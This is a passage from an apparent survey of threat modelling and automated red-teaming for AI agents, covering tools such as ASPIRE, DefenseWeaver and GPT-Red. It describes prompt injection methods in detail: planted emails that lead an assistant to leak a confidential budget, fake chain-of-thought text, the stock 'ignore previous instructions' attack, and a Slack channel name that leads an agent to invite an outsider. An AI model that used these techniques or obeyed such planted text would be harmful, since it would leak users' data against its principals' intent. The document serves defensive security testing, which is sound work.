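| Steps | 240 | 87 |
| Different techniques | 89 | about 29 |
| Quality of threats | 0.63 | 0.71 |
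| Quality of trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Quality of mitigations | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Technique matches judged defensible | 29% | 63% |
| Cost | $7.78 | $1.33 |
| Time | 9.2 minutes | 6.9 minutes |

ThreatForest's main advantage is that it produces more steps, but the number of defensible matches is similar in both versions. ThreatForest produced about 65 per application, and the single-call version produced about 55, assuming each of its 87 steps had one match. A reviewer would have to separate these from about 175 indefensible matches with ThreatForest and about 30 with the single call. The extra steps may still be useful, since a step can describe a real attack even if its label is wrong.

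Leo and colleagues attribute the bad matches to ATTACK-BERT. They are probably right, but the baseline doesn't prove it, because the single-call model labelled its own 87 steps, not ThreatForest's 240. A shorter list may contain a larger share of obvious, easily labelled steps. A cleaner test would have the language model label ThreatForest's steps. Leo and colleagues chose text similarity partly because labelling each step with a language model would cost more.

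They also trained another model on the raters' verdicts to filter out bad matches. On steps held back from training, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 75% for rejecting every match, but it recognised only 39% of the good matches. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), a benchmark based on the work of threat analysts, lists matching to ATT&CK techniques as a significant remaining difficulty for language models, so replacing ATTACK-BERT with a larger model would probably help but not solve the problem.

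### What 98% coverage means

ThreatForest's trees covered 98% of ATT&CK's tactics on average. The formula is

coverage = (tactics with at least one matched technique) / 14.

Five of the seven applications scored 14 out of 14, and the other two scored 13. But a single match is enough to cover a tactic, even if it's wrong. For example, ATTACK-BERT wrongly matched the insider's database permission to Serverless Execution, and that match counted towards coverage of the Execution tactic.

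Random labels would cover about as many tactics. ThreatForest matched an average of 89 different techniques per application. If a small tactic contains 4% of the techniques in the catalogue, the chance that 89 random picks all miss it is about 0.96^89, or just under 3%. If no tactic is smaller than that, random picks would cover more than 97% of the tactics on average. A coverage figure based only on the defensible matches would be more informative, but Leo and colleagues don't give one.

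The figure also depends on how MITRE defines its tactics. In April 2026 it split the Defense Evasion tactic in two, as MITRE's *Updates* (2026) explains, raising the total from 14 to 15. A tree that covered all 14 old tactics might cover only 14 of the 15 new ones, even though neither the tree nor the application has changed.

Even if the labels were correct, a bigger problem would remain, because the test can't show whether ThreatForest found 90% of the real threats or 20%. Tactics are the attacker's purposes, so a tree could cover all of them with one long attack on one database and omit every other way in. Measuring the share of threats found requires an independent list of the real ones, which this test didn't have.

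### Tests against lists of known threats

With such a list, an evaluator can calculate recall (the share of the listed threats that the tool found) and precision (the share of the tool's threats that are real). Suppose experts list 10 threats to the email assistant. A tool writes 12, and six of them match six different threats on the list. Its recall is 60%. Its precision appears to be 50%, but is higher if some of the other six are real threats that the experts overlooked.

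*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* uses a list of 745 known threats to 24 systems to compare three language models. The models work alone or as a pair of agents, with STRIDE as the framework. The abstract reports that they identified plausible threats, including some not on the list, but that their output lacked the depth and reliability of experts' work. It gives no recall figure.

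The list averages 31 threats per system. If ThreatForest's applications had as many, its 12 threats could match at most 39% of them, even if each matched a different entry. This comparison is rough because one analyst may write a single broad threat where another writes three narrow ones.

In *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) used six tools to generate 56 threat models of two applications with biometric login. They compared these with four sets of threats representing the work of novices and experts. The tools performed poorly overall, especially on the expert-level threats. How the tools prompted their models affected the results about as much as the models' reasoning ability did. The study matched threats by text similarity, so it may have missed threats that the tools found but worded differently.

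Models also make mistakes on the more limited task of sorting threats into categories. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested five models on sorting threats to 5G mobile networks into STRIDE categories. The highest accuracy was 72%. The three models with higher precision had lower recall than the other two, so they produced fewer false alarms but more omissions.

Newer models than those in these studies would probably score higher. But a company using one still couldn't tell how many threats to its own assistant the model had missed, because it has no complete list of threats to compare with.

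### Starting from a diagram

A tool can rely less on a language model by starting from a diagram that a person has drawn. *ThreatFinderAI* (Von der Assen, Huertas and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool of the same name, designed for systems that contain AI. The tool doesn't need a language model. The user builds the diagram from labelled shapes for data, models, processes and infrastructure, and the tool looks up the labels in a database that combines ATLAS, OWASP's AI Exchange and a report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

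In the demonstration, a fictitious company wants to add a language model from an outside provider to its customer service. ThreatFinderAI suggests threats such as customers' personal data leaking to the provider through the prompts, and countermeasures such as removing unnecessary data first. The user estimates one to three incidents, each costing $10,000 to $100,000, and the tool simulates the possible losses.

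Von der Assen and colleagues didn't measure how many threats the tool finds or misses. By design, the tool can suggest only threats already in its database, which prevents it from making up attacks but also from discovering new ones.

Regulations require carmakers to assess the threats to their vehicles, including threats to individual components. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes DefenseWeaver, a tool that uses a language model to automate most of this assessment. The user supplies a diagram of the car's electronics, with details such as software versions and debugging ports, and a threat scenario that specifies the attacker's goal, the entry points and the target component.

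Conventional software first lists every route through the diagram from an entry point to the target, leaving out routes that visit a component twice. It then divides each route into pieces, each centred on one component. A language model writes a small attack tree for each piece, based on the component's exact hardware and software. A second model joins the small trees into a complete one and can send back any that don't fit together. A third rates the difficulty of each attack. The system is based on GPT-4, further trained on attack trees from 116 scenarios that experts had analysed.

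The list of routes is therefore complete relative to the diagram, much like a tree that a program computes from a formal system model. The list of attacks along each route may still be incomplete, because it depends on what the language model comes up with.

Yang and colleagues used DefenseWeaver in four projects with carmakers, and testers confirmed 11 attack paths on real vehicles. The manufacturers and suppliers have since fixed them. In two of the cars, the attacker would take the same route from the entertainment unit, through a gateway, to the component that controls the doors. But one gateway ran an outdated encryption library, while the other had a newer version and an exposed debugging port. DefenseWeaver proposed a different attack for each.

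A working attack on a real car is much stronger evidence than a rater's approval. But Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the paths they tested failed, so the precision is unknown. Recall is also unknown because they had no full list of attacks on these cars. The testers also found part of the attack themselves. In one car, the tree pointed to the connection with the manufacturer's cloud service, and the testers then found the exposed keys and faulty update check that made the attack possible.

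Xiaomi and United Automotive Electronic Systems, a parts supplier, have built DefenseWeaver into their security systems, and it has generated more than 8,200 trees. This is evidence that companies use the tool, but not that its trees are correct. The 11 confirmed attacks came from only four scenarios.

In a separate comparison, seven security professionals drew trees for the four car components, a drone and a ship's navigation system. They then scored their colleagues' trees and DefenseWeaver's from 1 to 4 on five qualities, which did not include completeness. They did not know that a language model had produced any of the trees. DefenseWeaver's trees averaged 2.73 for novelty, compared with 1.33 for the experts' trees, and 3.71 for how well they fitted the system, compared with 2.58. DefenseWeaver took about 26 seconds per tree, while the experts took 36 minutes.

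Yang and colleagues argue that seven reviewers were enough because the first six experts' trees already contained everything in the seventh's. But the experts seem to have run out of new ideas while there were still attacks to find, since some of them missed the debugging port in the second car and DefenseWeaver's trees scored twice as high for novelty.

The drone and the ship provide a small test of recall. Earlier research had described two attacks on each, and DefenseWeaver reproduced all four. This is weak evidence because GPT-4's training data may have included that research. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the tool found anything new. One passage describes an additional attack on each system, while another reports none.

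DefenseWeaver also depends on the user to think of the threat scenarios. If the email assistant's owner asked only about leaked files, a tool like this might produce an excellent tree for that goal but nothing about false payment requests.

### Typical errors

The most common defect the checking model found in ThreatForest's threats was a reference to a component the application didn't have. Experts drawing trees by hand sometimes made the same mistake in the DefenseWeaver comparison. For the email assistant, a model might describe an attack on an attachment scanner that the company never installed. Such a mistake wastes a reviewer's time but is fairly easy to catch, especially once somebody tries to turn the step into a test and finds nothing to attack.

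Checking names against a list of components can also reject real threats. If ThreatForest's first step overlooks a component, its rule-based check will reject any threat that refers only to that component. It is therefore important that the person who reviews the initial summary catches missing components, since one omission can remove a whole group of threats before anyone sees them.

Generic threats are harder to filter out automatically because they are usually true. "An attacker could steal confidential data" applies to almost any company. A more specific threat, such as "An outsider could send an email that makes the assistant attach a confidential file to its reply", helps the owner see where to look. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti propose that a useful description should identify the design flaw and a remedy, explain why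 the threat matters, and fit the particular system. One of their bad examples, from STRIDE-GPT, is advice to keep a log of login attempts, which isn't a threat.

Another error comes from analysing each threat separately. ThreatForest writes its trees in parallel, so the model can't take one threat into account while working on another. Leo and colleagues explain that if an attacker could use the same stolen account both to take data and to gain further privileges, the tool models the account twice. Its report lists techniques that several trees share, but only after the model has written the trees. A shared weakness, like a flaw in the email assistant's outgoing filter, can then look like several smaller problems. The model may also miss attacks that combine two threats, such as a stolen password that lets someone change the assistant's settings so that a later injection works.

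A model that judges attack trees can also miss the same things as the model that wrote them. In the ThreatForest test, the raters came from the same model family as the writer, so Leo and colleagues had a model from another family score a sample of 56 items. Its quality scores were within one grade of the raters' 98% of the time, but they were identical only about half the time and tended to be higher. It agreed with the raters on 12 of 14 technique matches, which makes it less likely that the low score for matching was specific to one model family.

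A judge model's approval is much less reassuring about missing attacks than about listed ones. The judge can check an attack on the page, but to notice a missing one it has to come up with the attack itself. If neither model generates the idea of hiding instructions in a calendar invitation, the tree will omit that attack and the judge may still rate the tree as complete. Using a judge from a different model family helps only if it misses different attacks, and models trained on much the same public text may well miss many of the same ones.

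Human review is the main safeguard, but ThreatForest asks an expert whether any threats are missing only after showing them the 12 that the model wrote, which may steer them towards more of the same kind. The company could instead have the expert write a list before seeing the model's. That takes longer, but it also gives the company an independent list for estimating the tool's recall.

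## Turning a threat model into executable tests

An attack tree lists attacks that might work, whether a person or a language model drew it. To find out which ones do work, a team has to turn the leaves into tests that a program can run. The leaf "the model follows the instructions in that text" is too vague to run because it doesn't specify the text, where the attacker puts it, what the employee has asked the assistant to do, or what counts as following the instructions.

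### What a leaf needs

A test of a prompt injection needs at least four parts:

| Part | Example for the email assistant |
| --- | --- |
| A place to insert the attack | An email from an outside address in a test inbox |
| A normal request that triggers it | The employee asks the assistant to go through the unread mail |
| A concrete attack | The text of the planted email |
| A check that the harm occurred | A program searches the outgoing mail for the confidential file and an outside recipient |

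The employee's request is easy to forget because the attacker doesn't write it, but planted text does nothing until the assistant reads it. If the employee asks only about mail from the finance department, the assistant may never open the attacker's email. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich et al., 2026) describes a tool that searches for suitable requests. It writes an ordinary-looking request for each outside source the agent can read, watches what the agent does, and revises the request. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) applies a similar idea to attacks that need several tools in a row. Its program first finds a prompt that reliably makes the agent call the tools in the right order, then adds the attack.

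The check can go wrong too, because an assistant may claim to have sent a file when it hasn't, or claim to have refused after sending it. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents VERA, a testing framework that addresses this by first checking what has changed in the test environment, such as the messages in the outbox. If that doesn't settle the question, VERA checks the record of the agent's tool calls. It relies on the agent's reply only when the reply is itself the harm, for example if it contains a password. This order seems right, but VERA runs the check only when the attacking model reports a success, so if that model misses a leak, VERA records a failed attack.

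A test also needs a fixed starting state and limits on what the attacker can do. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) specify both in *GreyZone* for each of 46 attack scenarios in 10 existing agent applications. They connect one application, which automates email, to a Gmail emulator so that the tests can send mail safely. They reset the applications between runs because one attack can leave changes that affect the next. For the email assistant, the limits would let an outsider send mail to the employee but not edit the company's files. Without these limits, a test might count an attack as successful even though no outsider could carry it out.

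### How ASPIRE chooses its tests

A person could write all these parts by hand for every leaf. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google and Michigan State University that automates this work for prompt injections and doesn't need an attack tree. Before running any tests, the system reads the agent's description and tool list to find places where outsiders can put text, tools that fetch that text, and tools that can do damage.

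ASPIRE uses this to build a graph of possible paths. A typical path starts at an environment such as a mailbox, then goes through the tool that reads it, the text the model receives, the model's planning and an action tool, and ends with a change such as a sent message. The graph records what the testers have learned about the agent so far. It isn't a formal model of the system like the ones used to prove that an attack tree is complete.

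Two language-model roles then propose tests. The Explore role looks for kinds of harm that no test has achieved yet, while the Exploit role tries to cause harms already achieved from another place or by another method. Each proposal is a triple (C, M, E), where C is the consequence, M is the injection method and E is the environment that contains the planted text. Another model turns the triple into a runnable test by writing the user's request and the planted text, so the two roles only have to choose what to test.

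After each test, fixed rules check whether the intended harm occurred, and the record of the run must connect that harm to the planted text. A language model helps interpret the record and identifies where a failed attack stopped, but it can't confirm a vulnerability by itself.

ASPIRE uses the result to update the graph, marking each link as untested, supported, blocked, conditional (roughly, open only in some circumstances) or saturated (further tests would probably add little). In an illustration by He and colleagues, the agent reads text planted in a calendar event in all four tests, and in two of them it sends an email as a result. A route through a confirmation step is blocked, and a route into the agent's memory is still untested.

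### One triple on the email assistant

Suppose ASPIRE proposes this triple for the email assistant:

- **Consequence:** the confidential budget reaches someone outside the company.
- **Method:** the planted text looks like a routine business record, with no obvious command.
- **Environment:** an email from an outside address.

The tests might go like this (the results are invented):

1. The employee asks for a summary of mail from the finance department. The assistant never opens the planted email, so the test reveals nothing about how the model would respond to it.
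2. The employee asks for a summary of all unread mail. The assistant reads the planted email and mentions it in the summary, but sends nothing. ASPIRE marks the link from the inbox to the model as supported.
3. The employee asks the assistant to go through the unread mail and deal with anything outstanding. The assistant tries to send the budget, but the mail system refuses the outside address. The link from the model to the send tool is now supported, and the link from there to an outside recipient is blocked.
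4. The planted email gives the address of a supplier on the company's approved list. The mail system sends the budget, so ASPIRE changes the last link from blocked to conditional.

The first three tests would all count as failures in an attack success rate (ASR), but each calls for a different next step. The fourth succeeds, and it shows that the attacker needs access to an approved supplier's mailbox to collect the file, a condition the original attack tree left out.

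### What ASPIRE's success rates measure

He et al. tested ASPIRE in environments from two benchmarks. AgentDojo has four simulated settings: banking, Slack (a workplace messaging service), travel and office work. AgentDyn has three: daily life, shopping and the code-hosting site GitHub. A run lasts eight rounds, and each of the two roles can propose up to eight tests per round, for a maximum of 128.

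With Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash as both attacker and target, an average of 52.4% of the tests across AgentDojo's four environments caused the intended harm. The rate ranged from 35.4% for office work, the environment closest to the email assistant, to 75.3% for banking. The average for AgentDyn was 37.8%. Three defences against prompt injection, tested one at a time, reduced the AgentDojo average only to between 42.0% and 51.0%.

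The three attackers that He and colleagues used for comparison never exceeded 0.7%. The paper attributes the difference to ASPIRE's broader search, which is probably part of the explanation. But the attackers also had different tasks. The other three had fixed goals and user requests, and could change only the planted text. ASPIRE chose its own goals and requests, so if the target kept refusing to cause one harm, ASPIRE could look for an easier one.

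Choosing the user's request gives an attacker a particularly large advantage. For actions such as purchases and refunds, ASPIRE's instructions require the request to authorise the agent to act. In one reported success, the user asks the agent to check Slack for pending onboarding records and complete the remaining tasks. The attacker has named a channel to look like an onboarding record, and the agent invites an outsider to the workspace. Anyone who can name a channel could exploit this real weakness. But the agent had been told to complete such tasks, which makes it easier to mislead than an agent asked only to list the channels. A fairer comparison would let either every attacker or no attacker choose its goals and requests.

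The compared attackers can succeed under other conditions. VeriGrey, one of them, reached 67.8% on its own version of the success rate against the older Gemini 2.5 Flash in AgentDojo's environments.

A high success rate can also come from finding the same weakness many times, so He and colleagues count the distinct triples with at least one success across both benchmarks:

| Version of ASPIRE | ASR on AgentDojo | Distinct triples |
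| --- | --- | --- |
| Both roles | 52.4% | 96 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |

The Exploit role on its own has a higher success rate than the Explore role but finds less than a third as many triples. Exploration is therefore more useful for filling in an attack tree. Some of the advantage of using both roles may come from running more tests, since each has its own allowance of eight per round.

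When He and colleagues replaced the two roles with one general-purpose model that still had the graph, the success rate fell to 34.7%. Without the graph, it fell to 0% in all seven environments. They conclude that an attacking model can't find these routes without a map. The drop to exactly zero is somewhat suspicious, though, because ASPIRE's proposals normally have to name a path from the graph. Removing the graph may have broken other parts of the system as well as taking away information.

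The rate also depends on the attacking model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the attacker, it was 23.9% on AgentDojo, less than half the rate with Gemini 3.7 Flash against the same target. A company that used only the weaker attacker would have thought its agent much safer. Running several attackers is affordable, since the average cost per confirmed vulnerability ranged from $0.23 to $2.00.

### Starting from an existing tree

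*STAF* (Khule, Marksteiner and colleagues, 2025) generates tests for cars from an attack tree. A language model reads the tree and picks out the threats. The system then searches a database of automotive attacks and tests for relevant documents, and searches the web if it finds too few. The model uses these documents to write test scripts in Python, with instructions for setting up the test, cleaning up afterwards and interpreting the result. A language model then reviews the scripts and can send them back for improvement up to four times.

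GPT-4.1 wrote nine tests on its own and 60 with STAF, though only 22 of them were distinct. With STAF, the average score for relevance to the tree, completeness and readiness to run rose from 7.17 to 9.11 out of 10, but Khule and colleagues scored only three scripts for each version, so the exact figures don't mean much. DeepSeek-V3's failure is more informative. Its STAF scripts scored 8.83 for relevance but 0 for readiness to run, because they contained plain-English descriptions where code was needed.

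Even the better scripts needed manual changes. An attack tree rarely includes details such as the identifiers that a car's components use in their messages, so the model has to guess them or leave a gap. A wrong guess can produce a false pass. One script that GPT-4.1 wrote without STAF sends a malformed message to a component and reports a pass if there is no reply, so it could pass when the component is switched off. A STAF script for a similar attack is much better because it checks afterwards that the component still responds. STAF doesn't yet use errors from running the scripts to correct them, though Khule and colleagues plan to add this.

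An attack tree can also control the order of the tests. *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (Nakano, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2025) uses one to guide a language model through penetration testing, an attempt to break into a computer system with its owner's permission. The tree has 30 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, each with a status (to-do, in-progress, completed or failed), a record of what the model has found, and a list of techniques that may come next. The model chooses from that list and writes the commands. If a technique fails, the model returns to the previous choice and tries another.

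Nakano and colleagues compared this method with PentestGPT, in which the language model writes and updates its own task tree. They used 10 practice machines with 103 subtasks in total:

| Model | Subtasks completed with the fixed tree | With the model's own tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 72.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4 | 78.6% | 75.7% |

The weaker models often repeated steps when they managed their own trees. Gemini 1.5, for instance, kept requesting a network scan it had already received. GPT-4 completed only about three more subtasks with the fixed tree, but it needed roughly three times as many queries without it. All three models are old, and current ones probably need less help keeping track of a plan.

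The fixed tree also restricts the model to the techniques listed in it. Nakano and colleagues suggest that this helps when auditing a specific threat model, because the tester knows which actions the model may take. This restriction makes the method unsuitable for finding attacks missing from the tree. ASPIRE's Explore role is better for that, since it can propose consequences that nobody listed beforehand.

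### Putting results back into the tree

A successful test should change the tree as well as the leaf's status. In the email assistant example, the analyst would add the approved supplier as a condition under "the mail system allows the send". If an attack arrives by a route missing from the tree, such as the name of a Slack channel, the analyst should add a branch for it. The analyst should also look for similar routes, perhaps starting with other names that outsiders can choose, such as the names of attached files.

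Test results can also replace guessed probabilities, provided that the analyst counts each step separately. Suppose a team runs 40 tests on the email assistant. The assistant reads the planted email in 30 of them, tries to send the file in three of those, and gets it past the mail system in two. The values for the three steps are:

30/40 × 3/30 × 2/3 = 0.05.

The overall rate is 5%, but the leaf "the model follows the instructions" should get 10%, because only 30 tests gave the model anything to follow. Both rates describe only the tests that the team ran, and they could be far from those of a real attacker if a program like ASPIRE chose the tests by concentrating on whatever had worked before.

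Partial successes are also useful. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, measure how far an agent gets along a known harmful sequence of tool calls and use this to improve the next attack. They point out that a failed attack can still take the agent most of the way through the sequence. An owner who sees only the final result might miss that a single rule in the mail system is preventing the leak. Zhu and Yang also use the risky sequences they find to build a monitor that intervenes when an agent starts to follow a similar one.

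Each result needs enough detail for someone else to interpret it. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) recommends recording the attacker's assumed abilities, how they influenced the system, the objective the attack violated, the number of trials, the success rate, and the model's version and configuration. The version matters because an agent that passes at release may fail after a model upgrade, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns. The guide recommends keeping every successful attack as an automated test and running the whole set before each release. For the email assistant, this would show whether an old attack works again, but finding new ones would require a new search.

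### Why a failed test leaves a branch open

Failed tests alone don't justify deleting a branch. Zhou and colleagues explain that when a test finds no violation, the agent may have resisted the attack, or the testing tool may never have exercised the weakness. A delivery failure or a timeout isn't evidence of resistance either. *Future-Back Threat Modeling* (2025) likewise separates failed tests from tests whose results nobody could observe properly. For example, if the assistant's outgoing mail isn't logged, an empty log doesn't show that the file stayed inside the company.

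The agent may also have been unable to do the task. When Feng and colleagues ran each of their scenarios without an attack, the agents completed the legitimate task only 70.5% of the time on average. An assistant that can't attach files will pass every test for leaked attachments, but may fail them after an upgrade. Running the same request without the attack is an easy way to check whether the agent can do the task.

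Even a properly delivered attack can miss an existing weakness. Nakano and colleagues used practice machines designed to be broken into, so all 103 subtasks were possible, but GPT-4 with the fixed tree left about 22 unfinished. The program marked a technique as failed after five invalid commands, which measures the model's ability to write commands more than the machine's security.

Test results also depend partly on chance. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that analyses an agent's code, derives possible attack paths and tests them. On five coding agents, 70 paths yielded 44 confirmed vulnerabilities. The researchers then repeated the tests on one of these agents five times, using the same paths but new attacks each time. Each run found seven or eight vulnerabilities, with an average of 7.2, which means that four of the five runs missed at least one vulnerability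 that the best run found.

Lv and colleagues also tried AgentLens on OpenClaw, an open-source agent with 20 known vulnerabilities they could reproduce. AgentLens found 15. The other five were still real vulnerabilities, whether AgentLens missed the attack path or proposed it but wrote an attack that didn't work.

ASPIRE's results also show that a tool can seem safe in one test and be exploited in another. Its successful attacks used 25 of the 27 action tools in AgentDojo but only 27 of the 63 in AgentDyn, which He and colleagues attribute to the longer sequences of steps that AgentDyn's actions require. When they added a defence called Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, the total number of exploited tools rose from 52 to 58, so at least six tools were exploited only in the defended agent. The defence may have made some attacks easier, as He and colleagues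 suggest, or the first search may have missed them.

ASPIRE's reports treat failed attempts as places for further testing, and the email assistant's tree should do the same. The entry for the leaf might read "no success in 30 delivered attempts", with the attacker, the model version and the date. The company can close the branch if an engineer verifies from the mail system's code that the system can't send confidential files outside. Until then, the branch should stay in the tree, and the company should retest it when the model changes or a stronger attacker becomes available.

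## Searching automatically for attacks that work

How much a company can learn from 30 failed attempts depends on how the attacker chose them. A program that writes all 30 in advance may miss a weakness that another program would find by studying the first few refusals. Automatic search methods differ in what access to the target they need and what score they try to raise. Most try to raise the success rate, so they often find much the same attack over and over.

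### Earlier methods

Perez and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write test questions for another, and a classifier to pick out the harmful replies. In its simplest form, this method generates many questions and keeps those that draw harmful replies, so it needs only the target's replies. They also trained the question-writing model on its successful questions, an approach that later attackers have taken much further.

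GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, adds a string of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, to a request that the target would refuse. It then improves the string one token at a time. It uses gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would affect the output, to choose replacements that should make the target more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. GCG tries a batch of these and keeps the best. The finished string is often gibberish. Computing the gradients requires the target's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so a company that rents its model from a provider can't run GCG on it directly.

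PAIR, which Chao and colleagues published in 2023, only needs to exchange text with the target. An attacker model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and a judge's score, and revises the prompt. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which Mehrotra and colleagues published the same year, adds branching. In each round, the attacker model writes several variations of each prompt kept from the previous round. Another model discards variations that no longer fit the attack's goal, the target answers the rest, and only the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round.

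Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a version of TAP adapted to prompt injection. This version uses only the target's text, whereas another of Google's attacks, Actor Critic, also uses the target's probability scores, which can show that a failed draft came close to working.

Unlike in an attack tree, each node in TAP's search tree is a complete draft of an attack, and its children are rewrites of that draft. For the email assistant, one draft might ask for the budget outright, while its two children present the request as company policy and as a note from the finance department. All three belong under a single leaf of the attack tree, the one where the model follows the planted text. TAP also drops some drafts only because others scored higher, so a pruned branch isn't evidence that the approach would have failed.

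Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) searches for an attack to fill each cell of a grid. One axis lists categories of risk and the other lists styles of attack, according to *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), which presents a newer attacker designed for variety. Because the search covers every cell, a style that works well in one part of the grid can't crowd out the others. But people define the grid by hand, so it has no cell for a style that nobody listed.

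| Method | What it needs from the target | What it optimises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generate and filter | Replies | Nothing (it keeps whatever works) |
| GCG | Gradients | The probability that the target starts to comply |
| PAIR | Replies | A judge's score for one draft at a time |
| TAP | Replies | A judge's score across several competing drafts |
| Rainbow Teaming | Replies | The best attack in each cell of a grid |
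| Trained attacker | Replies, in large numbers during training | Average reward over many tasks |

The last row covers many of the strongest recent attackers. A trained attacker can use what it learned from earlier goals, while PAIR and TAP start from scratch on each one.

### The attacker that GPT-Red stands for

OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest published example of a trained attacker. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a numerical reward, to turn its leading models into attackers against the Atlas browser agent. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI scaled this up, starting from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and using roughly as much computing power as it spends on the reinforcement learning stage of a production model. The company keeps GPT-Red internal, according to Help Net Security's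 *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), so other companies have to test their assistants with something else.

For indirect prompt injections, Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who can change a single tool response or a few unimportant files. If the target searches the web, GPT-Red can replace one search result but can't alter the search tool. It also can't edit privileged files, such as the file where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent. Against the email assistant, it would control the body of one email.

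GPT-Red usually has access to the user's latest message and the original text that its attack will replace. It can test drafts on the target a limited number of times, and sometimes it gets a full record of what the target did in response, often including the probability of each token. By contrast, the outsider in the email assistant's threat model doesn't know what the employee will ask and can't watch the assistant work.

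The attacker practises with a terminal, where it can write files and run programs, and a second tool that submits a draft to the target and returns the result. GPT-Red learned to use the two together. In one case it wrote a script that tried several drafts five times each, and in another it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possible numbers.

Attacks are more efficient when the attacker can learn from each reply than when every attempt is independent. Wallace and colleagues gave an untrained attacker model the same number of queries, either as separate attempts or as a sequence in which it could use earlier replies. The attacker succeeded more often with the sequence, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

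### The training loop

GPT-Red and its targets train at the same time, in what Wallace and colleagues call self-play. They call the targets defenders. For a task like the email assistant's, one round would go like this:

1. The training program picks a defender and an ordinary task, such as summarising the unread mail.
2. It picks a place for the attack, such as the body of one email, and a goal for the attacker, such as sending a password to an outside address.
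3. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender and submits one. The practice runs don't count towards the reward.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. If it isn't, GPT-Red gets a reward of zero.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues from that point.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the original task.
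7. The program updates both models.

The defender's reward depends on finishing the task because it could otherwise resist every attack by refusing to read email. For direct injections, in which the attacker writes directly to the model, a program checks whether the defender broke a rule, such as never revealing a PIN. For jailbreaks, a language model scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful one possible. GPT-Red is trained to raise that score, and the defender is trained to lower it.

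The checks in step 4 are meant to stop GPT-Red from earning rewards for attacks that no real attacker could carry out. Some are ordinary software, which can reject a draft that is too long or breaks the format of a tool response, and others use a language model. In the jailbreak tasks, the checks also reject a draft that already contains the forbidden content and asks only for a translation, since the attacker would learn nothing new from the answer. Wallace and colleagues judge the checks highly effective, based on inspection rather than a measured error rate.

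Early in training, the attacks simply told the defender to ignore its previous instructions. Later attacks included what Wallace and colleagues call a fake chain of thought, planted text that imitates the private reasoning a model writes before it answers. The defender then treats the attacker's plan as its own. In smaller experiments with the same method, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy, and recovered when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker also did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, so the attacker wasn't just forgetting old strategies as it learned new ones.

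### Why training against one defender narrowed the attacks

Training an attacker with a reward of one point per success pushes it towards a single technique, even when other techniques also expose real weaknesses. Suppose that three techniques work on a defender 60%, 30% and 20% of the time (invented figures). The attacker averages 0.6 points per attack if it always uses the best technique, but only about 0.37 if it uses all three equally.

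In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker facing a single defender often settled on a narrow class of strategies, even though the defender was learning too. When they trained only the attacker, its strategies were more likely to narrow, and it became good at breaking the defender it practised on but did worse against others.

They therefore trained GPT-Red against a population of defenders, including models that were highly resistant to different types of attack. To see why this helps, suppose there are three defenders, and each fails 60% of the time against a different technique and never against the other two. An attacker that always uses the same technique averages only 0.2 points. One that knows all three techniques and uses its practice runs to find which works on each defender can average 0.6.

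In a test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that an early version of GPT-Red had found against one defender often worked less well on the other eight. This is good evidence that GPT-Red adapted to each model, but weaker evidence that it varied its attacks against any one of them, because it could have relied on a different technique for each. Variety against a single model matters to a company that wants to know about all the weaknesses in its own assistant. Wallace and colleagues report strong diversity even within the same training task, but they judged this by reading the attacks, without counting the techniques.

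Other automated attackers also settle on a narrow range of attacks, including some that weren't trained to attack. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, starts from the observation that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to come up with new ones that didn't work. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the attacker, without human guidance, against GPT-5.1. The attacks converged on a small set of templates that imitated trusted institutional sources, such as compliance policies and internal memos. These templates also worked on other models, so they were worth finding, but a company that saw only this list might conclude that fake memos were its main problem.

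Narrow attacks also make poor training material for a defence. Damianakis and Psounis describe an experiment in which researchers added machine-generated attacks, clustered around two templates, to a model's safety training. Afterwards, the success rate of a family of attacks that the model hadn't trained on rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### GPT-Red against people and GPT-5.5

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 public challenge in which people had tried to plant instructions for AI agents. They replaced the human-written attacks with new ones written by a model and used GPT-5.1 as the target. The goals and settings differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

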